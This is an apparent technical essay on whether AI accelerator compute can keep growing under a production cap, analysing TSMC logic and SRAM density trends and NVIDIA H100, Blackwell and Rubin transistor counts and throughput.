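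The tenfold gap overstates the test chip's advantage. The chip used 4-bit numbers, half of its input values were zero, and it ran at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range, where the clock is presumably close to its minimum of 152 MHz. At that speed, 800 mm² of such circuits would do about 1.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, while one Blackwell die does about 5 quadrillion. The chip is evidence that energy per operation can still fall a long way, but that would raise compute per accelerator only if heat, rather than area, is the limit.

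Tim Dettmers, who researches low-precision models at the Allen Institute for AI, takes the sceptical argument furthest. His core claim, according to the notes for FirstMark's podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*, is that "GPUs won't improve meaningfully" because of diminishing returns and the overhead of moving data. One reader of his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) objected that he had ignored analog hardware such as memristors, components whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through them. Such hardware remains unproven at scale, so it leaves faster growth possible in the long run but gives little reason to forecast it.

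Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, gave a more practical answer. According to the company's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers vastly underuse the chips they have, and that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold improvement. Better software raises the useful output of a capped stock of accelerators. But according to the Asterisk essay, GPUs spend at best 30% to 75% of training time calculating, so perfect use would increase output by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3, which is also a one-time gain.

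The deeper problem with the argument is that almost every past gain looks like a one-time gain in hindsight. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, has raised this worry about Moore's law, which was probably built from many such gains. A list of exhausted gains shows that particular sources have run out, but a forecast of slower growth also depends on new sources appearing less often, and the evidence for that is weaker.

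### If spending stops growing

Money is one reason growth might slow. In the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimates that repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050. He argues that companies can't keep raising their spending at the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Training compute now grows about 3.55-fold a year. Once budgets level off, he expects it to grow only as fast as compute per dollar, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year.

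The 1.4 assumes that hardware keeps improving at about its old pace, and the slowdown is in the number of chips bought. A commenter on the post gave an estimate more relevant to a production cap, because it separates compute per square millimetre of silicon from the area produced. He expected compute per square millimetre to grow 35% a year for the next few years and about 20% a year after that. The later rate is close to the 19% calculated above, but his was a rough personal estimate and the agreement may be a coincidence.

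Another participant argued that even this might be too high. If sustaining the rate of improvement takes ever more research spending, and chip companies fund research from sales, then flat sales would mean flat research budgets and a sharp drop in progress. Nesov replied that chip research takes many years to produce results, so the spending boom of the 2020s may still be producing improvements in the 2030s. A production cap could also constrain research budgets, because it would limit the number of units over which a company could recover the cost of a new design, though higher prices per unit might make up for that.

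### Where the two views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions about hardware. In each case the two sides expect to see different things.

| Question | Expected if past growth continues | Expected if growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| Logic density | Each node still fits many more logic transistors into the same area, and stacked layers take over when flat shrinking ends | Each node adds less than the one before, and the gains end in the 2030s |
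| SRAM | Designers move memory onto separate or stacked dies and keep the compute die for arithmetic | Bit cells stay almost the same size, so memory takes up more of every new die |
| Die size | Packages go from two dies to four and beyond, and still work as one accelerator | The second die was a one-time doubling, and larger packages run into problems of cost, assembly and communication |
| Heat | Better cooling and power delivery let TDP keep rising while energy per operation falls | Energy per operation falls more slowly than transistor counts rise, so designers must lower the clock or leave parts of the die idle |
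| Precision | Developers use 4-bit numbers for most work, and new formats or sparsity bring further gains | Four bits is close to the minimum, and much work still needs 8 or 16 |

Neither side has to be right on all five factors, because faster growth in one can offset slower growth in another. Suppose logic density rises only 10% a year but the number of dies in a package doubles every four years. If throughput follows the number of transistors, it would grow 31% a year, not far below the 36% trend. If TDP kept rising at its historical 8.6% a year, performance per watt would have to improve 20% a year. By Dally's accounting, manufacturing has contributed about 10% a year, so better design would have to contribute the other 10% a year without help from shorter number formats.

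## Whether logic transistors are still getting denser

Logic density, the number of logic transistors per square millimetre, is still rising, but each new process node adds less than the one before. TSMC claimed a 1.8-fold gain for N5 over N7 and now claims 1.2-fold for N2 over N3. These figures support the expectation of slower growth. Yet Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell on the same number of compute dies, more than a forum estimate had predicted a year earlier. This is partly because of how engineers make circuits smaller and partly because of what NVIDIA chose to put on the die.

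### How a logic cell shrinks

Chip designers build logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits for simple jobs, rather than placing transistors one at a time. One such cell is a two-input NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The cells in a library all have the same height so that software can line them up in rows.

A cell's width depends on the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next. Its height depends on how many wires have to cross it and on the metal pitch, the distance between neighbouring wires. *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) gives a gate pitch of 51 nanometres and a metal pitch of 35 nanometres for N5. The densest N5 cells have room for six wires, so they are 210 nanometres tall. A NAND gate has four transistors and is typically three gate pitches wide, or 153 nanometres. At that size,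 a square millimetre holds about 31 million NAND gates, or 124 million transistors.

The most direct way to shrink a cell is to reduce a pitch. N4, a refinement of N5, has a gate pitch of 49 nanometres and a cell height of 206 nanometres. Multiplying the two gives an area 6% smaller than N5's, which matches the saving TSMC claims. But pitches now shrink slowly, because finer patterns are harder to print and thinner wires have more resistance. The first version of N3 reduced the gate pitch to 45 nanometres. That alone would make it 1.13 times as dense as N5, but TSMC claimed 1.7 times, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Five 3nm Process Technologies, Adds FinFlex For Design Flexibility* (2022).

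Much of the rest comes from shorter cells. From N16 to N3, TSMC's transistors are FinFETs, in which current flows through thin upright fins of silicon and the gate covers each fin on three sides. A transistor with more fins carries more current and switches faster, but it needs a taller cell. The densest N5 cells have two fins per transistor. For N3, TSMC (2022) introduced a choice of fin combinations, from 3-2 for speed to 2-1 for density and low power. Every transistor needs at least one fin, so designers cannot shorten cells by removing fins many more times.

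Engineers also change the process and the cell layout together (design-technology co-optimisation). On N5, TSMC eliminated the strip of unused silicon that neighbouring cells used to need between them by letting the silicon run on continuously. On N3, it added contacts that align themselves with the gate, so the gates can sit closer together without short circuits. Such changes can add as much density as a smaller pitch does, but each can be made only once because it removes a particular piece of waste.

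### What the newer transistor structures add

N2 uses gate-all-around transistors, which replace the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate. According to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, the gate's closer control reduces leakage current when the transistor is off, which allows engineers to make the transistor smaller without losing performance. Stacking the sheets also provides more current without widening the transistor, as extra fins would.

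TSMC's move from N3 to N2 improves energy efficiency more than logic density. TSMC lists N2P, the version of N2 that it expects most customers to use, at 1.2 times the logic density of N3E, the mainstream version of N3. At the same speed, N2P needs 36% less power.

A16 keeps the same kind of transistor but moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. On earlier nodes, that wiring shares the front of the chip with the wires that carry signals, so moving it leaves more room for signal wires. The transistors do not shrink, but designers can pack cells more tightly where they previously had to spread them out to make room for wiring. TSMC puts whole-chip density at up to 1.10 times that of N2P, and Wccftech reports a gain of 8–10% for both logic and SRAM. Moving the power wiring provides this gain only once, so the next node with backside power has to increase density by other means.

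Stacking transistors would be a bigger change. Digital circuits use two complementary types of transistor, which today sit side by side in each cell. A complementary FET, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. In principle this could halve the area the pair needs, although the cell would still need room for wires to reach both levels. SemiWiki's *TSMC A16 Process Technology Wiki* places CFETs on the long-term roadmap, without a date. All the nodes TSMC has announced through 2029 use a single layer of nanosheet transistors, so any gain from stacking at TSMC will probably come in the 2030s.

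### TSMC's figures from N7 to A14

TSMC publishes figures for logic density, which covers only logic cells, and for chip density, which describes a mixed die. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) defines that die as 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. The chip density figure is lower at every step because SRAM and analog circuits shrink less than logic.

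| Step | Newer node in volume production | Logic gain | Mixed-chip gain | Logic gain per year | Mixed-chip gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 2020 | 1.8× | 1.5× (calculated) | 34% | 22% |
| N5 to N3E | 2023 | 1.6× | 1.3× | 14% | 8% |
| N3E to N2 | 2025 | 1.2× | 1.15× | 10% | 7% |
| N2 to A16 | late 2026 or 2027 | about 1.1× | 1.07–1.10× | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 | 1.23× | 1.2× | 7% | 6% |

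The mixed figure for N5 follows from numbers reported by James, a contributing editor at *Semiconductor Digest*. SRAM on N5 takes 75% of the area it took on N7, and analog circuits take about 85%. A typical mixed die therefore shrinks to

> 0.5 ÷ 1.8 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.67

of its former area, which is a 1.5-fold gain in density.

The yearly rates depend on the production dates used. N7 went into volume production in 2018, and the last row assumes three years between N2 and A14. For the N3 generation, the table uses N3E, which reached volume production a year after the first version. insideHPC's *TSMC Holds 3nm Chip Ceremony in Taiwan, 2nm on Way* (2023) reports the same 1.6-fold logic gain for the first version, so using that version's date would raise the yearly rate to about 21%. But Patel and Ahmad expected few companies other than Apple to use the first version, because it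 was expensive and hard to manufacture. Rubin uses N3P, a refinement of N3E.

Growth in logic density has slowed at every full step in the table. Multiplied together, TSMC's figures for each step give a 2.4-fold gain from N5 in 2020 to A14 in 2028. By contrast, N7 had three times the logic density of N16, which TSMC began producing in volume only three years earlier.

The mixed figures follow a different course, with most of their slowdown coming at N3, when the yearly rate fell from about 22% to 8%. The rate has barely changed since. A14's mixed gain is almost as large as its logic gain, which suggests that SRAM will shrink on that node too. For a whole accelerator die, the evidence fits a drop to a lower rate of density growth better than a decline towards zero.

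TSMC's claims also need checking, because they describe the density a customer could achieve with suitable cells. Patel and Ahmad, citing measurements by the site Angstronomics, put the real gain in logic density from N7 to N5 at about 1.52-fold, well short of the advertised 1.84. If they are right, the first yearly rate in the table should be about 23%, and growth in logic density has slowed less sharply than it appears from TSMC's figures. For N3E, a test with an Arm processor core showed a 1.56-fold gain in the densest arrangement, close to TSMC's claim.

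They also estimated that an N3E wafer costs about 35% more than an N5 wafer. Since most designs gain only about 30% in density, each transistor would cost the same or slightly more. This removes one of the old reasons to move to a new node quickly. Blackwell came out in 2024 on an N5-class process even though N3E was already in volume production. Under a production cap, cost per transistor would probably matter less, since a company allowed to sell only a fixed number of accelerators can charge more for each.

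### What TSMC announced in 2026

TSMC's 2026 announcements do not suggest that transistors will shrink faster. A13 will take up 6% less area than A14 and enter production in 2029, and N2U will offer 2–3% higher logic density than N2P in 2028 (TSMC, 2026). Both are cheap upgrades that let customers keep most of an existing design.

A12, which matters more for accelerators, combines A14's smaller transistors with backside power and should also enter production in 2029. TSMC has given no density figure, but Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2. If so, the density of a mixed die would rise another 1.2-fold over two or three years, or 6–10% a year. TSMC now plans to release a new node for AI and other high-performance chips only every two years, while continuing to release one for phones every year.

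A16's production date is less certain than its density. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said in April 2026 that the process would be ready that year but that volume production would probably begin in 2027, depending on customers. In August, Design & Reuse's *TSMC Completes Development of 1.6nm A16 Process; Mass Production Set for Q4* (2026) put the start of mass production in the last quarter of 2026. The two dates may reflect different thresholds for mass production.

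TSMC plans to reach A12 and A13 without High-NA lithography, which uses newer, more expensive machines that can print finer patterns. Zhang said of High-NA that "one day they may have to use it", but that the company's engineers keep finding ways to shrink transistors with existing equipment. This helps the case for continued shrinking, because TSMC could still adopt High-NA for the nodes after 2029. It is unclear how much density that would add, and at what cost.

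### Rubin as a test of the slowdown

Rubin's transistor count provides a check on these claims in an AI accelerator. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.62 times as many as Blackwell's 208 billion, and both use two dies near the reticle limit.

A 2025 forum estimate was that Rubin would have about 1.4 times as many transistors as Blackwell, because the dies could hardly get any bigger and density would rise from roughly 130 million transistors per mm² on Blackwell's process to 180 million on Rubin's. TSMC's mixed-chip figures imply a smaller gain of about 1.3-fold, since N3P is about 1.35 times as dense as N5 on a typical die and Blackwell's process is itself slightly denser than N5. Rubin's actual gain was larger than both figures and close to what TSMC claims for logic alone.

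Part of the difference could come from die area. NVIDIA has published no exact die area for either product. If Blackwell's dies measure 800 mm² and Rubin's fill the full 858 mm², density rose only 1.5-fold. If those areas are swapped, it rose 1.73-fold. HWCooling estimates about 800 mm² for Rubin, so there is little reason to think the dies grew.

The larger complication is the input/output circuits, which connect the accelerator to other chips. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that NVIDIA moved these circuits off Rubin's compute dies and onto separate small dies, known as chiplets. One holds the connection to the CPU, and a larger one holds the links to other GPUs. HWCooling inferred the same arrangement from photographs and thinks the chiplets probably use an older process. NVIDIA gives the 336 billion transistors as a total for the GPU, without a breakdown. ServeTheHome's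 *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report of the company's technical talk in August, has no breakdown either, so it is unknown whether the total includes the chiplets.

If the compute dies kept the same area, the chiplets would have to hold 45 billion transistors, or 13% of the total, for density on the compute dies to have risen only 1.4-fold. At the H100's average density, that many transistors would take up about 460 mm², more than half the area of a compute die. That is implausible for chiplets made up largely of analog circuits, which contain few transistors for their size. If Rubin's dies grew by the maximum 7%, 24 billion transistors in the chiplets would be enough. The forum estimate could therefore still be right about density, but only if the dies grew and the chiplets hold tens of billions of transistors.

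Moving the input and output circuits off the compute dies can also raise the dies' average density, whichever way NVIDIA counts transistors. In Blackwell, these circuits took up part of each compute die but held few transistors. If they filled 10% of the die and held almost none, giving that space to ordinary circuits would raise the average density 1.11-fold without shrinking any transistor, and the remaining gain would be about 1.45-fold. The 10% is only an illustration, but Rubin's transistor count could rise faster than its process improved for this reason.

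The step from the H100 to Blackwell is clearer evidence that design affects density. Both use N5-class processes, yet the transistor count per die rose from 80 billion to 104 billion. Even if Blackwell's dies fill the whole 858 mm², density rose 1.23-fold, and TSMC's N4 refinement accounts for at most 1.06-fold. NVIDIA must have gained at least another 1.16-fold through its choice of cells and mix of circuits. A larger share of SRAM would have this effect, because SRAM on N5 has about 200 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with the 124 million calculated for NAND gates.

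From the H100 to Rubin, transistors per compute die rose 2.1-fold in four years, or about 20% a year. Products therefore show no slowdown yet, but Rubin benefited from the step from N5 to N3, for which TSMC claimed a 1.6-fold gain in logic density, and accelerators have not yet taken the smaller steps that follow. TSMC's mixed-chip figures imply that moving from N3P to A16 would fit about 1.2 times as many transistors in the same area. If an accelerator made that move two years after Rubin, the gain would be 9% or 10% a year. NVIDIA might again beat the mixed-chip figure through better design, although it has already moved much of the input and output off the compute die.

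### Why denser transistors do not always mean more throughput

The densest cells are rarely the fastest. N5's high-performance library has a gate pitch of 57 nanometres and a cell height of 280 nanometres, so a cell with the same number of gates takes up 49% more area than in the dense library. Using the high-performance library where part of the chip needs a high clock rate therefore lowers the density there by about a third. Packing transistors more tightly also concentrates their heat, which can force a lower clock rate.

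Like the A100, Rubin has processing blocks that NVIDIA leaves unused. HWCooling counts 124 blocks on each die in NVIDIA's diagrams, or 248 in total, of which only 224 are active. The spare blocks let NVIDIA sell dies with small manufacturing defects, but they make up about a tenth of the total, and their transistors are included in the transistor count even though they add nothing to throughput.

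Designers also decide which arithmetic gets the new transistors. According to Chu and colleagues, each of Rubin's processing blocks does twice as many FP4 and FP8 operations per cycle as Blackwell's, but the same number of BF16 operations. They put the number of active blocks at 160 for Blackwell and 224 for Rubin, and the clock speeds at 1.90 and 2.38 GHz. FP4 throughput therefore rises 3.5-fold (1.4 × 1.25 × 2). BF16 throughput, without the doubling, should rise 1.75-fold, but NVIDIA lists only 1.6-fold, perhaps because it rounded the figure or assumed a lower clock for BF16.

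Dividing dense throughput by the transistor count shows the result. The B200 here is the 1,200-watt version.

| TeraFLOP/s per billion transistors | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 12.4 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| FP8, dense | 24.8 | 24.0 | 52.1 |
| FP4, dense | none | 48.1 | 104.2 |

Dense BF16 throughput per transistor fell by about 4% from the H100 to Rubin, which could be due to rounding. But throughput per transistor in each clock cycle fell by roughly 20% between Blackwell and Rubin, from about 6.3 BF16 operations per million transistors on the B200 to about 5.0 on Rubin. This larger decline doesn't show up in throughput per second because Rubin has a faster clock. At Blackwell's clock rate, Rubin would reach only about 3.2 petaFLOP/s in BF16.

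The forum estimate that BF16 throughput would double came from multiplying a 1.4-fold gain in transistors by a possible 1.4-fold gain in clock rate. The transistor count rose by more than that and the clock rate by only 1.25-fold, but the product was still 2.0. BF16 throughput rose only 1.6-fold because NVIDIA used much of the new silicon for narrower number formats.

The decline in BF16 operations per transistor is therefore a design choice and is little evidence of a physical limit. NVIDIA could reverse it by giving more of the die to 16-bit arithmetic and less to FP4 and FP8. If throughput per transistor and silicon area per accelerator stay constant, mixed-chip density gains of 6–10% a year would loosen a production cap by the same percentage. Compute per accelerator would take 7 to 12 years to double from density gains alone, compared with 2.3 years on Epoch AI's historical trend.

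## Why on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking

TSMC's mixed-chip density lags behind its logic density mainly because of SRAM, the fast memory on the compute die that supplies data to the arithmetic units. The smallest memory cell on N2, which entered volume production in 2025, is the same size as the smallest one on N5, from 2020. But SRAM probably fills only a modest part of an NVIDIA die, so the lack of shrinkage slows growth in compute but doesn't stop it.

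### The six-transistor cell

An SRAM bit cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input. Each inverter feeds the other, so the pair holds one of two stable states while the power is on. The other two are access transistors, each of which connects one inverter's output to a wire called a bitline. Each column of cells shares a pair of bitlines, and each row shares a wordline, a wire that switches on the row's access transistors.

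To read a cell, the surrounding circuits charge both bitlines and then switch on the access transistors. On the side that holds a 0, current flows from the bitline through the access transistor and the inverter's pull-down transistor to ground. The bitline's voltage drops slightly, and an amplifier at the end of the column detects the drop. But the same current raises the voltage inside the cell, and if the access transistor is too strong compared with the pull-down transistor, the bit flips.

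Writing, by contrast, requires a strong access transistor. The circuits hold one bitline at zero volts and pull that side of the cell down through its access transistor, which must overpower the inverter's pull-up transistor. An access transistor weak enough for safe reading can therefore be too weak for writing. Wang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *A Process-Aware Hybrid Si/IGO Monolithic-3D 6T SRAM with BEOL Pass-Gates*, simulated this trade-off in a cell for a 2-nanometre-class process. When they widened the pull-down transistors from 10 to 20 nanometres, reading became safer, but the margin for writing shrank and writes took about 5% longer.

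Smaller transistors make the balance harder to achieve because they vary more. The threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on, differs randomly between transistors, and the spread is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the transistor's area. Halving the area therefore widens the spread by about 40%. *A 65-nm Reliable 6T CMOS SRAM Cell with Minimum Size Transistors* (2024) calls this variation the most important barrier to small cells with a high manufacturing yield.

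A signal in ordinary logic passes through many gates, whose variations partly cancel out, but each memory cell has to work by itself. The H100's 50 MB second-level (L2) cache has about 400 million cells, so a failure rate of one in a million would leave 400 bad bits. Spare rows and error correction can fix some failures only if they are rare.

A memory's weakest cells generally have less margin for error at lower voltages, so every memory has a minimum voltage for reliable reads and writes. A product manager at the chip-design company Arteris said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* that supply voltages have hardly fallen on recent nodes. Designers can add assist circuits that briefly adjust the wordline or bitline voltage, but those circuits take up space.

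Designers also cannot shrink the cell by removing fins, as they did in logic, because the densest FinFET cells already have only one fin per transistor. In *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?*, Fukuzaki of TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to measure them, attributes the widening gap between SRAM and logic since 2018 to this difference.

### Cell sizes from N7 to N2

| TSMC node | Volume production | Smallest bit cell (µm²) | Cells per mm² with nothing around them (million) |
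|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | 0.027 | 37.0 |
| N5 | 2020 | 0.021 | 47.6 |
| N3, first version | 2022 | 0.0199 | 50.3 |
| N3E | 2023 | 0.021 | 47.6 |
| N2 | 2025 | 0.021 | 47.6 |

WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the first version of N3 made the memory cell 5% smaller, but N3E returned it to its earlier size. The densest cells on Rubin's N3P process are therefore probably the same size as those available for the H100.

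Early reports gave a smaller cell for N2. Tom's Hardware reported about 0.0175 µm² before TSMC presented the process at IEDM, a conference on transistor technology, in December 2024. But Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, found no cell size in TSMC's paper, only the density of complete memory arrays. The abstract on TSMC's research site gives that density as about 38 megabits per mm². Somebody probably calculated the smaller cell size from that density, since multiplying N3E's 0.021 µm² by the ratio of the old density to the new, 31.8 ÷ 38, gives almost exactly 0.0175 µm².

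That calculation wrongly assumes that cells fill the same fraction of the array on both nodes. TSMC published the cell size in February 2025 at ISSCC, a circuit design conference. Its summary, on its research page *Memory*, gives a 0.021 µm² cell and a density of 38.1 megabits per mm², 1.1 times that of the previous node. At that density, cells fill 80% of the array, compared with 67.5% on N7 by Jones's figures.

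TSMC gained the extra density by using less circuitry around the cells. Unselected cells leak a little current onto their bitline, and if there are too many of them, the amplifier cannot pick out the selected cell's signal. According to *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025), this limited TSMC's FinFET designs to 256 cells per bitline. Nanosheet transistors leak less relative to the current they carry when on, so N2 allows 512 cells per bitline and needs fewer amplifiers and write circuits for the same number of cells. This kind of saving is limited, because if the cells already fill 80% of the array, removing everything else would make it only 1.25 times as dense.

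On N3E, neither the memory cell nor the finished memory became noticeably denser than on N5. On N2, the cell is still the same size, but the finished memory is about 10% denser.

Intel's 18A process, a competitor to N2, has the same 0.021 µm² cell, down from 0.024 on Intel 4. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) puts the densest memory from both TSMC and Intel at 38.1 megabits per mm². This removes the advantage claimed in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A*, which relied on the 0.0175 figure. The design-software company Synopsys reached a similar density with older FinFETs, but at less than half the speed, according to a summary of the IEEE Spectrum article in Semiconductor Packaging News. Density therefore depends partly on how much speed the designer will give up.

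Memory close to the arithmetic units has to be fast, and the cells for it have also shrunk little. At ISSCC 2026, the phone-chip maker MediaTek reported that logic area fell 40% from N5 to N2, but the high-current version of the six-transistor cell shrank only 2%. An eight-transistor cell, which has separate transistors for reading, shrank 18% (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026, *ISSCC 2026*).

TSMC does not appear to have published a memory cell size for A16 or A14. A16's 8–10% gain in chip density comes from a test on an Arm processor core, not a memory array, according to the VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). Backside power may not shrink the memory cell itself. Intel found that putting its backside power connections inside the cell made the cell significantly larger, although TSMC's connections have a different design.

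The outlook for A14 is slightly better. TSMC's claims of 1.23 times the logic density and 1.2 times the mixed-chip density imply that SRAM and analog circuits together become about 1.17 times as dense, assuming its usual mix of circuits. This inference is rough, because the same mix would give N3E only a 1.23-fold gain over N5 if SRAM and analog circuits did not shrink, while TSMC claims 1.3-fold.

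### The effect on a whole die

Suppose SRAM fills a share *s* of a die and logic fills the rest. If logic becomes *L* times as dense and SRAM does not shrink, the density of the whole die rises by a factor of

> 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *L*)

If memory takes up 30% of the die and doesn't shrink, while logic becomes 1.6 times as dense, the same circuits need 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 1.6 = 0.7375 of the old area, so the die becomes 1.36 times as dense. If memory takes up 50%, the die becomes 1.23 times as dense. Accelerator designers usually keep the die near the reticle limit and fit more circuits on it. If they keep the same balance of memory and logic, the number of arithmetic units per die grows by the same factor as density.

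Memory's share of the die area on a real accelerator is hard to establish. *DICE* (2026), a proposal for a GPU-like processor, notes that public area breakdowns of commercial GPUs are limited. But the H100's memory capacities give a minimum. The complete die has 144 processing blocks and 60 MB of L2 cache, according to Chips and Cheese, a site that tests processors. Each block has 256 KB of registers and 256 KB of combined first-level cache and shared memory, so the die holds 132 MB in total. At WikiChip Fuse's density estimate for a 0.021 µm² cell, that much memory would take up 33 mm², or 4% of the die.

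The true share must be larger, because memories near the arithmetic units use bigger cells and more surrounding circuits, and the total leaves out many small buffers. But even at three times the area per bit, it would be only 12%. Microsoft's Maia 200, a single-die accelerator on N3P, has 272 MB of SRAM. The same method gives at least 8% of a reticle-sized die, or 24% at three times the area per bit. *V-Rex* (2025), a research design for processing video, uses 18% of its core area for on-chip memory. These figures suggest that 30% is too high for NVIDIA's accelerators and that 50% applies only to designs built around SRAM.

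| SRAM share on N5 | Density gain, N5 to N3E | Density gain, N5 to A14 | Growth per year, 2020–2028 | SRAM share on A14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60× | 2.40× | 11.6% | None |
| 4% | 1.56× | 2.27× | 10.8% | 9% |
| 12% | 1.49× | 2.05× | 9.4% | 25% |
| 30% | 1.36× | 1.69× | 6.8% | 51% |
| 50% | 1.23× | 1.41× | 4.4% | 71% |

The table uses TSMC's logic figures, assumes that SRAM does not shrink at all and treats the rest of the die as logic. For a die that starts with 12% SRAM, the stall lowers annual density growth by about two percentage points, which is noticeable but far from enough to stop it. A small SRAM share may also help explain why Rubin's transistor count rose more than TSMC's mixed-chip figures implied, since those figures assume that 30% of the die is SRAM.

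The loss grows with each node because memory, which barely shrinks, takes up more of the die. WikiChip Fuse calculated that in a hypothetical chip with 40% of its transistors in SRAM, memory would take up 17.6% of the area on N16, 22.5% on N5 and nearly 30% on N3.

### Why arithmetic units need memory nearby

If a designer avoided this loss by leaving the amount of SRAM unchanged and filling all the new space with Tensor Cores, those cores would often be idle. The H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while its main memory, the stacks of chips beside the die, delivers 3.35 terabytes per second. *FlashSampling* (2026) calculates the ratio as 295 operations per byte for the H100 and 281 for the B200. Unless the chip performs about that many operations on each byte it fetches, its arithmetic units are idle some of the time.

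On-chip memory makes this reuse possible. Suppose one processing block of the H100 computes a tile of 128 by 256 results in a matrix multiplication. At each step it loads 128 numbers from one matrix and 256 from the other, or 768 bytes at 16 bits each. It multiplies every number in the first group by every number in the second and adds the products to its running totals. That takes 65,536 operations, or 85 per byte loaded. *FlashSampling* puts the L2 cache's bandwidth at about 12 terabytes per second, so the H100 needs 82 operations per byte to stay busy, and the tile is just large enough. The running totals, at four bytes each, take up 131 KB, half of the block's registers.

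Doubling the number of Tensor Cores in each block without raising the L2 bandwidth would require twice as many operations per byte. The tile would have to be twice as wide and twice as tall, so its running totals would take up four times the space, or 524 KB, which is twice the block's register capacity. Without the extra memory, the Tensor Cores would be idle about half the time. Raising the L2 bandwidth would also work, but the extra wiring takes up area and uses energy.

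Adding FP8 and FP4 throughput puts less pressure on SRAM than adding the same amount of 16-bit throughput. Halving the bits per number doubles throughput but also halves the bytes per number, so the same tile still provides enough reuse.

Some workloads reuse little data. When a model generates text for a single user, the chip fetches each weight from main memory and uses it for one multiply-add per token (a word or part of a word). Main-memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, and a somewhat larger cache hardly helps because the weights do not fit in it. Ramin Farjadrad, chief executive of Eliyan, told Semiconductor Engineering that processors often reach only 20% utilisation or less because of memory. Eliyan works on connections between chips, so he has an interest in the problem, but low reuse can easily produce such figures.

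### Moving the cache to another die

If SRAM shrinks almost not at all on a new node, chip companies have little reason to pay for the newest node to make it. They can put a large cache on a separate die, made on an older process, and stack it with the compute die. AMD has sold processors with a cache die bonded on top since 2022. It already uses stacking in an AI accelerator, the MI300X, which has a 256 MB cache in the base dies underneath its compute dies.

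However, moving the cache would free little space on an NVIDIA die. Registers and first-level caches have to stay next to the Tensor Cores, so only the L2 cache could move. On the H100, L2 takes up about 2% of the die at the highest density, or 6% at three times the area per bit. Moving it would be a one-time gain that makes room for about 6% more of everything else.

A separate cache may also be slower. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200* gives 14.7 terabytes per second for the MI300X's large cache. The B200's L2 reaches 21 terabytes per second within one of its two partitions and 16.8 when data crosses between them. The MI300X needs less bandwidth from its large cache because it has smaller L2 caches in front of it, so the comparison does not show a limit on stacking. Intel's research chip M3DProc, which bonds an 18A die to an Intel 3 die and shares SRAM across both, is more encouraging.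 Ahmad and colleagues report that stacking raised throughput by almost 40% and that crossing between the dies had a negligible effect on energy efficiency.

Stacking is more useful for adding memory than for freeing area. *LLMET* (2026) modelled an A100 with 1 GB of cache instead of 40 MB. The extra memory would need about 330 mm² at N7's density of 25 megabits per mm², which would push the 826 mm² die far past the reticle limit. The simulated die grew by at most 23% when the memory was built in layers above the logic.

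A Synopsys manager told Semiconductor Engineering that stacked SRAM is economical only for high-end chips, because of packaging costs, heat and a lack of standards. AI accelerators are high-end chips, so cost is less of an obstacle for them than for most products. A production cap that counts packages would not discourage stacking either.

### Smaller cells and more reuse

Wang and colleagues propose keeping the six-transistor circuit but moving the two access transistors into the wiring layers above the silicon. In their simulations, the cell takes up 18% less area than the densest conventional design for the same process, and writes are 42% faster, but standby power is about 35% higher. They based the model on measurements of a real transistor but have not built the cell, so it will not help the next few accelerator generations.

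Memory cells with fewer transistors could save more area. *Heterogeneous Memory Design Exploration for AI Accelerators* (2026) describes two-transistor cells that take up 69% or 35% of the area of a six-transistor cell, depending on the materials. These cells store data as a charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh them. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC's researchers are also trying to build DRAM, the denser memory normally used as main memory, inside a chip's wiring layers. Both would work better for a large cache than for the registers beside a Tensor Core.

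MediaTek's solution is closer to practical use. Although its cell has ten transistors, it is 22% to 63% denser than the standard eight-transistor cell. It saves space because pairs of cells have equal numbers of the two complementary transistor types. Conventional cells have unequal numbers and need special layout rules that waste space. The design would replace eight-transistor cells rather than smaller ones, so it would help only the parts of an accelerator that use eight-transistor memory.

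Designers can also use each number more times after reading it from memory. In Google's TPU v4 accelerator, every number that enters a matrix unit takes part in 128 multiplications, compared with four in the A100, according to *TPU v4* (2023). The A100 therefore reads its on-chip memory more often. However, part of a large matrix unit sits idle when the matrices are too small to fill it.

Software can increase data reuse on existing chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that FlashAttention computes attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, in tiles small enough to stay in SRAM. The chip then never has to write the full grid of intermediate results to main memory.

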